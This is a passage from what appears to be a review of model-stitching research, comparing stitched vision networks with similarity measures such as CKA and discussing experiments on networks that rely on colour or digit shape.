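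They then stitched three self-supervised networks (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) into a supervised network on ImageNet, all with the 50-layer ResNet design. A self-supervised network learns its representation from images without labels, and only a simple classifier on top of it uses labels. The penalty was at most five percentage points. These pairs are better evidence than pairs of supervised networks, because training on labels cannot have arranged the sender's classes into clusters.

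CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had recommended because it reliably matches corresponding layers across networks trained from different random initializations, gave different results from stitching. When Bansal and colleagues compared a SimCLR network with a supervised one on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded three points. Their summary table puts this CKA range next to the five-point figure, but the two come from different experiments. They conclude that the networks differ only superficially, in directions that do not matter for classification. That is fair if only classification matters, but a bird's pose would also count as superficial by that standard.

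Training senders on weaker labels did surprisingly little damage to their early layers. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects, a label that carries at most one bit. Others learned from CIFAR-10 with 10% or 50% of the labels randomised. In each case, the first half of the sender's layers worked about as well with a standard ten-class receiver as a standard sender's did. A sender trained on entirely random labels did worse. Early layers evidently keep content that their own network's task does not require.

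The prediction about better senders also held. Bansal and colleagues trained a receiver on 10,000 images and stitched in senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The 25,000-image sender improved the receiver's performance, and the 5,000-image sender reduced it, mainly at middle layers. The 10,000-image sender is a useful control because it shows what the stitching layer achieves without a better-trained sender. Longer training and greater width had similar effects. CKA between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks fell as low as 0 and did not indicate which network was better.

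They also tested whether the layers that seemed to need little data could be trained on 5,000 images, then frozen while the other layers were trained on the full set of 50,000. With about half the layers frozen, accuracy came within two or three points of the original network's.

### What an untrained sender excludes

These successes would mean little if the stitching layer could solve the task by itself. To check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18 into a trained receiver. The penalty was low at early cuts but high at late cuts, so the stitching layer cannot make up for an untrained sender at late cuts.

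The number of filters in the first layer helps explain the early result. If the layer has 64 filters, each applied to a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, then each patch contains 27 numbers, and 64 random filters almost always preserve all of them. Before the nonlinearity, an affine map can therefore turn the random filters into whatever filters the receiver learned, so a successful stitch at that point is no evidence that the two networks learned anything in common. CKA has the same weakness, since its scores were also high between the early layers of the trained and untrained networks.

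The control does not rule out that a stitch merely pairs up clusters of classes. An untrained network has not learned to cluster robins separately from wrens, so it would fail at a late cut for that reason alone. A network that had learned clusters from quite different cues could still pass. Even "snowflakes" might therefore stitch together at late cuts, which weakens the contrast between the two scenarios. The middle layers are the best evidence for "Anna Karenina", because merely pairing clusters is harder there.

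### Where accuracy and similarity scores part

Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in the same year. They trained ResNet-20 and a simpler ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. They also trained a larger network, Inception V1, on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The networks in each pair started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different order. With soft-label matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most cuts. Direct matching often did fairly well, but accuracy collapsed at several layers.

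Their worst result came right after ResNet-20's first convolutional layer, where the stitched network kept only 80% of the receiver's accuracy. This is odd if early layers are the most interchangeable. The layer probably stitches poorly because it has only 16 filters, which can preserve at most 16 of the 27 numbers in each input patch. Two networks may keep different parts of the patch, and no stitching map can restore what the sending network has discarded. This explanation is consistent with their finding that wider networks stitch better.

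They also stitched an ImageNet sender into a CelebA receiver. At the last cut, the hybrid kept 97.0% of the receiver's accuracy, but they point out that always giving the more common answer for each attribute would score 87.6% on the same scale. Measured from that baseline, the hybrid lost about a quarter of the receiver's advantage. For two CelebA networks, the loss was negligible.

One experiment compared stitching with similarity scores by starting from the direct-matching solution and training the stitching layer further on soft labels. As the stitched network improved, the translated activations became less like the receiver's own, as measured by both CKA and R², the share of the receiver's variance that the map reproduces. R² had to fall because training began at its highest possible value, but the fall in CKA was less predictable.

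In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to keep accuracy high while making CKA low. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. The sender and receiver were the same network, so the low score cannot reflect a difference in what they had learned. It shows how far a map can move activations before the late layers begin to make mistakes.

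The map itself is not always unique either. Csiszárik and colleagues trained several stitching layers for the same pair of networks from different random starts, kept the accurate ones, and averaged them in pairs. The averages were also accurate at most layers, but often not at the first three. A single accurate map therefore can't be treated as the only translation from one network's features to the other's.

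Tests on single units found much less similarity. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations (2018)*, Wang and colleagues searched two networks for matching single units, or small groups of units, and found almost none. Layers near the output were similar as a whole, which they took as a sign that the layers were aligned with the output, not that their representations were alike in themselves. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise found that direct matching failed once most entries of the map were zero, although soft-label matching worked better. The content that stitching finds in common is usually spread over many units.

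### Vision foundation models

Most of these pairs were small networks that had learned from the same kind of data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision transformers with different training data and objectives. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text. The main test was to sort satellite photographs into 62 kinds of land use, with 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing. Their usual stitching layer, applied to each token separately, was a small two-layer network with a ReLU, which is more flexible than an affine map.

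The standard objectives often failed at early cuts. With DINOv2 as the sender, SigLIP 2 as the receiver and a cut at layer 2 of 24, task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a linear classifier on the intact SigLIP 2's final features. Direct matching made the activations at the cut very similar, but the final features still differed substantially. Mai and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers amplified the small remaining errors. Insulla and colleagues' bound accounts for such amplification through the Lipschitz constant.

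To address this, they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's final features, without labels, and only then trained it on the task. This raised accuracy at layer 2 from 25.1% to 51.7%. The networks and the family of maps had not changed, so the earlier failure was due to the training and not to missing content.

At layer 22 the same pair reached 71.8%, about 18 points above the 53.5% of the linear classifier on SigLIP 2. To check where the gain came from, Mai and colleagues inserted the same stitching layer into a single network and trained it in the same way. This "self-stitch" of SigLIP 2 reached 68.9%, so about 15 of the 18 points came from the extra trained layer, which had learned much of the satellite task itself. The table compares all the pairs they tested at layer 22.

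| Sender → receiver | Stitched network | Sender's self-stitch | Receiver's self-stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| DINOv3 → SigLIP 2 | 72.4% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv3 | 69.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2 → DINOv3 | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3 → DINOv2 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 71.9% | 69.9% | 60.7% |
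| CLIP → DINOv2 | 64.0% | 60.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → CLIP | 71.9% | 68.9% | 60.7% |
| CLIP → SigLIP 2 | 62.9% | 60.7% | 68.9% |

Eight of the ten combinations beat both self-stitches, and CLIP is the sender in the two that fail. Mai and colleagues treat CLIP as the main exception, but other combinations also fail at earlier cuts. At layer 6, for example, DINOv3 stitched into SigLIP 2 reached 45.0%, against 50.5% for SigLIP 2's self-stitch.

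The sender largely determines these scores. Every stitched network is within 3.4 points of its sender's self-stitch, whatever the receiver. CLIP's last layers score 60.7% with one sender and 71.9% with a better one. This is unsurprising when only two of the receiver's layers remain, but it makes the result a poor test of whether two networks represent photographs the same way.

Mai and colleagues interpret the gains over both self-stitches as a fusion of complementary knowledge. The stitched network never runs the receiver's early layers, so all its information about a given photograph comes from the sender. Any fusion must therefore come from the receiver's late layers extracting something that the sender's own late layers do not. The gains are small: DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP 2 gets 31 more of the 1,612 test photographs right than the better self-stitch does. But most of their tests on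 moths, butterflies and aircraft also show gains, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

They replaced the two-layer map with a linear one to see how much the extra flexibility mattered. At layer 2, with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 26.1%. In the opposite direction it fell only from 53.8% to 50.3%, and at layer 22 it fell by about two points or less in both directions. A linear map is therefore nearly enough at late cuts, but some early stitches depend heavily on the two-layer map.

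In another experiment, Mai and colleagues trained the stitching layer solely to reproduce the receiver's final features on 1.1 million general images. They then fitted a linear classifier to the stitched network's features for the satellite task. Stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 at layer 22 reached 53.8%, almost the same as the 54.7% reached with a stitching layer trained on satellite images. Mai and colleagues see this as a sign that the two representation spaces are fundamentally aligned. The result shows that the stitching layer is not specific to one task. But the classifier was new, so it could adapt to whatever features the stitched network produced. Using a classifier already fitted to the intact SigLIP 2 would have been a harder and more informative test.

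### Stitching without a trained stitching layer

One way to stop a stitching layer from learning the task is to do without it. Moschella and colleagues did this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication (2022)*. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar its activations are to each anchor's:

`relative(x) = (cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, aₖ))`

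Here z is the activation vector of the input x, a₁ to aₖ are those of the anchors in the same network, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one network puts a photograph at (3, 4) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same layout turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with the photograph at (−8, 6) and the anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so the relative representation is again (0.6, 0.8). Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave the relative representation unchanged, so no training is needed to correct for them. A classifier trained on one network's relative representations can then be tried directly on another's.

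In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) replace the cosine with a path length. They draw a straight line from an input's activations to an anchor's, divide it into short steps, run a decoder at each step, and add up how far its output moves. They assume that networks trained on similar data learn the same underlying surface in different coordinates. This idea is related to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a single representation of reality.

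They tested a ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2 on stitching and retrieval. For stitching, they trained a classifier on one network's relative representations and used it on another's. For retrieval, they took a photograph's representation in one network and ranked the candidate representations from the other by their similarity to it. The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the same photograph, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over pairs of networks.

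| Similarity to anchors | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 retrieval | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 90.7% | 0.129 | 54.9% | 0.221 |
| Path length, decoder trained on classes | 95.5% | 0.047 | 50.1% | 0.412 |
| Path length, decoder trained to tell individual images apart | 91.5% | 0.387 | 47.9% | 0.566 |

On CIFAR-10 the class decoder gives the best accuracy and the worst retrieval. Its retrieval score of 0.047 is what one would get if the right photograph always ranked about 21st. The relative representations place photographs in the right class but barely identify individual ones, partly because a class decoder ignores most differences within a class. With a decoder trained to tell images apart, the same networks do much better at retrieval, so they share some information about these differences, which the 95.5% accuracy does not measure.

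These methods rule out the possibility that a map trained on a pair of networks has learned to pair their classes arbitrarily, because the classifier never trains on the second network. If it has learned that robins resemble the robin anchors, it will succeed only if the second network also puts robins near those anchors. But this could happen even if one network recognises robins by plumage and the other by song, because both would place new robin films near the robin anchors. The geodesic version reintroduces some training, because each network needs its own decoder, although no decoder is trained on the pair.

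An autoencoder compresses an image into a vector and then reconstructs the image from it. Yu and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. With only five anchors, they used the path lengths to guess which activations in the two networks belonged to the same image, and fitted a linear map to these guesses. One network's decoder could then reconstruct images from the other's activations almost perfectly, judging by the examples they show. This requires much more information than the image's class, since knowing that an image contains a shoe is not enough to reconstruct that particular shoe.

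### Which meanings of shared information the results support

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Places sender in an ImageNet receiver | The sender carries information about labels it never learned, and AlexNet's late layers can use some of it |
| Different random starts and self-supervised senders | An affine map makes nearly as much label information usable by the receiver as its own early layers do |
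| Sender trained on animals against objects | Early layers carry usable information about finer classes than their own task requires |
| Vision foundation models | The receiver can use the sender's label information, with help from a map that learns much of the task |
| Relative representations with a classifier | Both networks place inputs of a class near the same anchors |
| Autoencoders with relative geodesic representations | Both networks keep much of the content of the whole image in linearly related form |

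The results most strongly support the claim that the networks share usable information about the label. None of them establishes that two networks rely on the same cues, because the experimenters tested the networks only on ordinary images. The experimenters also did not compare the networks' invariances, as later work did with robust and non-robust networks.

There is also little evidence that networks use content in the same way in later computation. Soft-label matching comes closest to providing it, since the stitched network must also reproduce the receiver's mistakes. But any stitched network uses only the receiver's late layers for the later computation, so the test leaves out the sender's late layers, which might use the same content quite differently.

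## Whether stitching passes basic checks on a similarity measure

Most of the stitching experiments described so far joined layers at the same depth. High accuracy in these experiments would mean less if layers with quite different roles stitched together just as well. Two simple checks can reveal whether they do. Kornblith and colleagues proposed that, between two networks of the same design with different random starts, a similarity measure should rate every layer as most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network. Balogh and Jelasity added that, within one network, it should rate every layer as most similar to itself, which they consider a bare minimum for any definition of similarity.

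### Late layers stitched into early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Later blocks of a ResNet output smaller grids, so the stitching layer also had to resize them. It shrank grids with a larger convolution and enlarged them by copying each value into a square.

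Accuracy stayed near 90% whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even when the last block of one network fed the earliest layers of another. The researchers had expected each sender layer to match only one or two receiver layers at about the same depth. Stitching early sender layers to late receiver layers worked badly. Larger ResNets with 18 and 34 layers showed the same pattern. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching layer was not solving the task by itself.

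Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Networks may keep most of the fine detail of an image up to their last layers, contrary to the usual view that they discard it. Alternatively, the stitching layer may "hack" the receiver by feeding it activations that are unlike any it normally gets but still produce the right answer. They also note that late-to-early stitching should work even if a late layer has kept only the class, because the stitch only has to pass on the class.

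To test the hacking explanation, they trained a second set of stitching layers to match the receiver's activations directly. If the task-trained layers were hacking the receiver, their output should have been many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's own activations than the output of the directly matched layers. It was usually further, but by less than they had predicted, and they drew no conclusion. They also stitched intermediate layers back to the input to produce pictures. Pictures from deeper layers of the sender had less detail, which is weak evidence against the idea that all the detail survives.

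A late-to-early stitch can succeed even if the sender has kept only the class of each image, because an affine map can rearrange clusters of classes. The stitched activations are then likely to be unusual for the receiver. The receiver's own early activations differ greatly between two photographs of robins, and a sender that has kept only "robin" cannot reproduce those differences. A successful stitch is therefore good evidence that the sender carries the label, but not that it carries anything else in the receiver's early layers.

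### How often each measure picks the right layer

Balogh and Jelasity measured how often stitching fails the two checks. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks (small vision transformers with 12 blocks) on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For task-loss matching, they started each stitching layer from the direct-matching solution, trained it for 30 epochs on the labels, and scored it by relative accuracy.

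Direct matching gives a functional score, which is the relative accuracy of the stitched network, and a structural score, which is based on the remaining distance between the translated activations and the receiver's own. The table shows how often the layer with the best score was the right one. The first row shows how often a random guess among 8 ResNet blocks or 12 transformer blocks would be right.

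| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Across networks, ResNet | Across networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, functional | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, structural | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

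Task-loss matching failed to pick the layer itself for 29 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 91 of the 120 transformer blocks. On the transformer blocks, it was barely better than guessing.

The perfect scores within a network are only weak evidence for CKA and structural direct matching, because both pass this check by construction. The CKA between a representation and itself is always 1, and the identity map always leaves a distance of zero. Failing the check is still a serious fault in a measure.

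Many of the failures of task-loss matching are probably near-ties, where the wrong layer scores only slightly higher than the right one. In the ResNet results that Balogh and Jelasity print in full, the receiver's layers after block 1 kept 100% of their accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, with block 1, 2 or 8 as the sender. With block 5, the worst sender, they still kept 97%. These networks classify about 94% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so one point of relative accuracy is about 94 images, and a difference of a few dozen images can change which layer ranks first. In these cases, task-loss matching can't distinguish the layers, which is still a serious problem for a similarity measure.

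The same results depend heavily on the direction of stitching. Block 8 stitched into the place of block 1 kept 100% of the accuracy, whereas block 1 stitched into the place of block 8 kept only 40%. Task-loss matching may be measuring how easily the receiver can use the sender's label information, rather than how similar the two representations are. That would explain the asymmetry, since the class is easy to read from the last block but not from the first.

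All the measures do poorly across transformers. Balogh and Jelasity say that this agrees with earlier work on vision transformers, but don't explain it. One likely reason is that the blocks of a ViT-Ti are hard to tell apart. ResNet-18 changes the size of its grids every two blocks, whereas every ViT-Ti block outputs the same number of tokens, with 192 numbers each, and adds its results to its input. Picking a neighbouring block counts as an error in this check. Two transformers may also divide the work differently among their blocks, so the block at the same depth may not always be the right answer.

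### Activations that the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity propose that the failures occur because training on labels leads the stitching layer to produce out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike those the receiver produces from ordinary images. This is close to the hacking explanation. To test their proposal, they trained a separate detector network for each layer.

The detector first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from the receiver's own activations at that layer. Balogh and Jelasity then trained it further to give a low "energy" to activations from CIFAR-like images and a high energy to activations from a large set of unrelated images. With s₁ to s₁₀ as the detector's raw scores for the ten classes, the energy is

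`energy = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀))`

With ten classes, the energy is about −25 if one class scores 25 and the rest score 0, but about −2.3 if they all score 0. A low energy therefore means that the activations strongly resemble those of at least one familiar class.

They then compared the energies of stitched activations with those of the receiver's own activations, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector can't separate the two groups by energy, and 1 means it separates them completely.

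| Sender block → block it replaces | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 2 → 1 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 8 → 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 → 4 | 99% | 0.51 |
| 6 → 6 | 100% | 0.89 |
| 8 → 7 | 100% | 0.10 |

When block 8 replaces block 1, the stitched network is as accurate as the original, although the detector can separate all its activations from real ones. Balogh and Jelasity found the same pattern in a ResNet they built with grids all the same size. This rules out resizing as the cause, even though enlarging a small grid makes it unnaturally smooth.

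The most surprising result came from stitching block 6 to itself. Training started from the identity map, which reproduces the intact network exactly, yet it ended with a stitch whose activations the detector usually flagged as unusual. Accuracy had almost no room to improve, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, which is probably why training moved away from the identity map.

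Balogh and Jelasity treat values near 0.5 as normal and don't discuss values far below it. At a value of 0.10, the detector rated the stitched activation as more typical than the real one in 90% of comparisons. The stitched and real activations clearly differ, perhaps because training moved the class clusters further apart than they are in the receiver.

Unusual activations convincingly explain why stitches between distant layers succeed, but they do not explain every failed check. Block 2 can replace block 1, and block 5 can replace block 4, with almost no loss of accuracy and with activations that the detector does not flag as unusual. Neighbouring layers may be too similar for accuracy to distinguish them. AUROC also doesn't measure how much the unusual activations affect the receiver, since a small shift in a direction that doesn't affect its late layers could be as easy to detect as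 a large one.

### What direct matching repairs and where it is too strict

Direct matching doesn't reward activations outside the receiver's normal range. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, it gave high accuracy only when the detector classified the translated activations as normal, and low accuracy otherwise. It also found the corresponding ResNet layer far more often than task-loss matching did. Success with direct matching therefore supports the stronger claim that an affine map of the sender's activations comes close to the receiver's own activations for each input. Even this doesn't establish that the networks rely on the same cues, as later experiments with invariances show.

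Direct matching can still be too strict, because it counts errors that the late layers ignore. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, add that Balogh and Jelasity's version may do worse than it should because it uses only 100 images and does not update the running averages that the receiver's normalisation layers use to rescale activations.

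Balogh and Jelasity's own ImageNet results also suggest that direct matching can be too strict. Direct matching gave very low scores between late layers even within a single network, especially for transformers. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that ImageNet was too hard for such small networks and left them with brittle representations.

Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a compromise called functional latent alignment. It trains the stitching layer without labels to match the receiver's activations at the cut and at every later layer before the classifier. They used it to re-examine stitches between distant layers and concluded that the high similarity is a real property of how the networks process images, not an artefact of training on the task. This contradicts Balogh and Jelasity's explanation.

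Class information could account for much of the similarity under the new objective too, because the objective gives each matched layer equal weight by default. With an early cut, most of the weight falls on later layers, where the receiver's activations increasingly cluster by class. A sender that has kept little besides the class could match those layers fairly well.

### What a failed stitch shows

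Balogh and Jelasity reject the success of task-loss matching as evidence that two representations are similar, but they accept its failure as evidence that the representations are functionally dissimilar. They do not explain why. Presumably, the reason is that task-loss matching trains on the labels and can use activations that the receiver never normally produces, so if it fails despite these advantages, the representations must be hard to reconcile.

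Smith and colleagues consider a failure inconclusive, because training may have missed a good map. They trained their own ImageNet stitches for 20 epochs without tuning the settings, and suspect that slightly longer training might have prevented some of the failures. They add that a stitch can also fail because the sender separates the classes of its own task poorly, which would already show in its ordinary accuracy.

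The meaning of a failed stitch depends on the depth of the cut. If only averaging and a linear classifier follow the cut, the training loss is convex in the stitching layer's parameters, so gradient training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Given enough training, a failure there shows that no affine map makes the sender's label information usable by that classifier. This guarantee does not hold when nonlinear layers follow the cut. For example, Mai and colleagues roughly doubled the accuracy of one early stitch just by changing how they trained it.

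Even a conclusive stitching failure does not show that the sender's activations lack the relevant information. When block 1 replaced block 8, the stitched network classified only about 37% of test images correctly, which is 40% of the intact network's accuracy. But the intact network classifies about 94% correctly, and its later blocks receive only block 1's output. That output must therefore contain the label information, even though the receiver's last layer cannot extract it through an affine map. Balogh and Jelasity's inference is reasonable at late cuts if "dissimilar" means that the receiver cannot use the sender's activations, but Smith and colleagues are right that it does not show that information is missing.

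### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

Picking the right layer is only one way to judge a measure. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ask whether a measure responds to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and ignores changes that do not (specificity). They did not test stitching. They compared CKA with two other measures:

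- **Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
- **PWCCA** looks for pairs of directions, one in each representation, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations with more weight on the important directions.

To test sensitivity, they removed directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those in which its activations vary least. A linear classifier on the full representation could tell positive from negative sentences with 80% accuracy. They counted a measure as detecting the removal once it gave a larger distance between the full and reduced representations than between two BERT networks with different random starts.

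| Measure | Directions removed before it noticed | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed most of the damage. This happened because the directions with the largest variance dominate its score. Suppose a representation has one direction with a variance of 100 and ten with a variance of 1. If we delete the ten small directions, the CKA between the original and the remainder is still 0.9995, even if those ten carried all the information about the label.

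PWCCA, by contrast, was not specific enough because it was too sensitive to random initialization. It measured layer 7 of one BERT network as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in the first network.

Ding and colleagues turned these ideas into a score. They take the representation with the highest classifier accuracy as a reference. For every other representation, they record how far its accuracy is below the reference's and how far the measure places it from the reference, then compute the rank correlation between these two quantities. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the accuracy gaps put the representations in the same order.

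Balogh and Jelasity applied this score to direct matching on image classifiers. The table gives some of their rank correlations.

| Test and networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching, functional | Direct matching, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity, ImageNet ViT | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Specificity, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
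| Specificity, ImageNet ResNet | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | not significant |
| Specificity, ImageNet ViT | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Functional direct matching is the most consistent, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend it partly for this reason. But the comparison favours it, because its score is an accuracy on the same labels that the linear classifier predicts. If removing directions destroys label information, both accuracies will tend to fall. Task-loss matching might do well for the same reason, but Balogh and Jelasity did not include it, so these tests don't show that direct matching is better.

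The tests also define function only by classifier accuracy. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a measure tracks usable label information, but it does not show whether the measure would detect a difference in the cues networks use.

Ding and colleagues also found reason to doubt that a good measure should ignore the random start. They examined 100 copies of one BERT network, which other researchers had fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally good on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances between their representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with rank correlations from 0.46 for CKA to 0.57 for PWCCA. On a harder test involving numbers, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.12. So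 a measured difference between two networks that differ only in their random start may sometimes reflect a real difference in how they behave.

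## Experiments with networks known to use different cues

In most stitching experiments, nobody knows which cues the networks rely on, so the results can't be checked against a known answer. Smith and colleagues controlled the training data so that they knew which cues each network used, then tested whether stitching could distinguish the networks.

### Training data that force a choice between colour and shape

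The experiments use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. In the version called Correlated, every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one, and so on through ten colours, so a network can learn the labels from the colour, the shape or both. Each of the other versions leaves only one of these options.

| Training set | What the images show | Label |
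|---|---|---|
| Correlated | a digit on the background colour that goes with it | digit and colour agree |
| Digit | a digit on a random background colour | the digit |
| Colour | a random digit on a background colour | the colour |
| Colour-Only | a plain patch of colour, no digit | the colour |

Each colour also varied randomly from image to image, so a network couldn't just memorise ten exact values.

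The design imitates shortcut learning, in which a network learns a pattern that predicts the labels in its training data but may not hold elsewhere. Two laboratories could train networks on Correlated images and end up with one that relies on colour and one that relies on digit shape. Both would score well until tested on an image such as a 7 on a red background. A useful comparison method should detect the difference before such a test.

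### Colour networks in front of a shape network

The first stage follows Bansal and colleagues' procedure. The receiver is a ResNet-18 trained on Digit, so it can only have learned to use shape. Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layer to predict the labels of Correlated images and tested it on the same task. They cut the networks before each of the four residual blocks and before the final linear classifier.

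Every sender passed at every cut, including the one trained on Colour. All the stitched networks were more accurate than the intact Digit network. The table gives the accuracy on Correlated images for the cut before the first residual block.

| Network | Intact | As sender, with Digit as receiver | As receiver, with Digit as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
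| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The intact Colour-Only network does badly because it never saw a digit on top of its colours. (The main text gives over 98% for every network on these images, which doesn't fit this row.)

Smith and colleagues also use these figures to argue against the idea that a sender has the better representation if it improves the receiver. Colour-Only improves Digit, and Digit improves Colour-Only, so each would have to be better than the other. This contradiction arises partly because the baseline is the unstitched network. Digit rises from 97.8% to 99.5% when stitched to itself, so the stitching layer alone can account for 1.7 of the 2.1 points that Colour-Only seems to add. The stitching layer trains on images whose colour indicates the label, and may learn to use colour information that remains in Digit's early layers.

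Smith and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection to this first stage. The Colour network's training images all contained digits, and nothing in particular pushed the network to discard digit shape. If its early layers still encode the outline of a 7, the stitching layer can pass that outline on, and the Digit receiver can use it as usual. The stitch would then accurately reflect what the sender's representation contains, even though the sender's own answers depend on colour.

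Their control with untrained senders strengthens the objection. Randomly initialised ResNet-18 senders also beat the Digit baseline, though by less than the trained senders did. In VGG19, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections, an untrained sender did better than Digit stitched to itself. Because random weights can pass the test, passing or failing it provides very little evidence about learned cues. Results also vary with the architecture. In a small network similar to LeNet, a colour sender reached only about 77% at the two early cuts but 97% or more at the two later ones, compared with 88% for the intact receiver.

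### Rank and smaller stitching layers

To look for differences that accuracy misses, Smith and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the activations just after the receiver's first layer. They counted the principal directions along which the activations' variance was at least a thousandth of the largest. When the cut came before the second or third block, Digit and Correlated senders gave clearly different ranks, although both stitched successfully. Smith and colleagues treat a difference in rank as extra evidence that the senders learned different information, and equal ranks as no evidence either way.

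Rescaling a direction can change the numerical rank without changing the content. Suppose two directions have variances of 1 and 0.002, so the rank is 2. If a stitching layer halves the scale of the second direction, its variance falls to 0.0005 and the rank becomes 1, even though the next layer could exactly undo the change. The measured gap may therefore come partly from how training scaled each stitching layer.

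Smith and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by making the stitching layer simpler. They added an L1 penalty (λ times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's parameters), which pushes many of the parameters towards zero. They compared a colour network stitched into a digit network with the same colour network stitched into itself.

| Cut before | Colour → digit, λ = 0.01 | Colour → digit, λ = 0.1 | Colour → itself, λ = 0.1 |
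|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 99.90% | 96.06% | 98.74% |
| Block 2 | 99.96% | 99.09% | 93.12% |
| Block 3 | 100% | 99.83% | 88.16% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 59.96% | 85.74% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 66.07% | 23.07% |
| Linear | 100% | 99.92% | 88.97% |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty already dominated the loss, but the stitch still worked at every cut. At λ = 0.1, the mismatched pair did better than the network paired with itself at four of the six cuts. At λ = 1, both pairs fell to about 10% at the last two cuts. No tested setting reliably made the mismatched pair fail while the matched pair still worked.

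### Colour patches in a network that only knows digits

The second stage used images without shapes, so that no shape information could leak. The receivers were networks trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, which classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The sender was a Colour-Only network, and Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches. The stitched network had to output "0" for red, "1" for green and so on, and it was 100% accurate at every cut.

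The obvious objection is that the stitching layer has learned a task the receiver was never trained on. Smith and colleagues accept that this departs from Bansal and colleagues' setting, but say they did it deliberately because it was the only way to exclude a leak. Their position is stronger than that reply suggests, because red already goes with 0 and green with 1 in the Correlated images. A plain red patch is therefore a Correlated image with the digit removed and the label unchanged. A sender that discarded all shape and kept only the background would produce much the same activations for both, so it should also stitch into a digit network on Correlated images. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces a sender that discards shape so completely.

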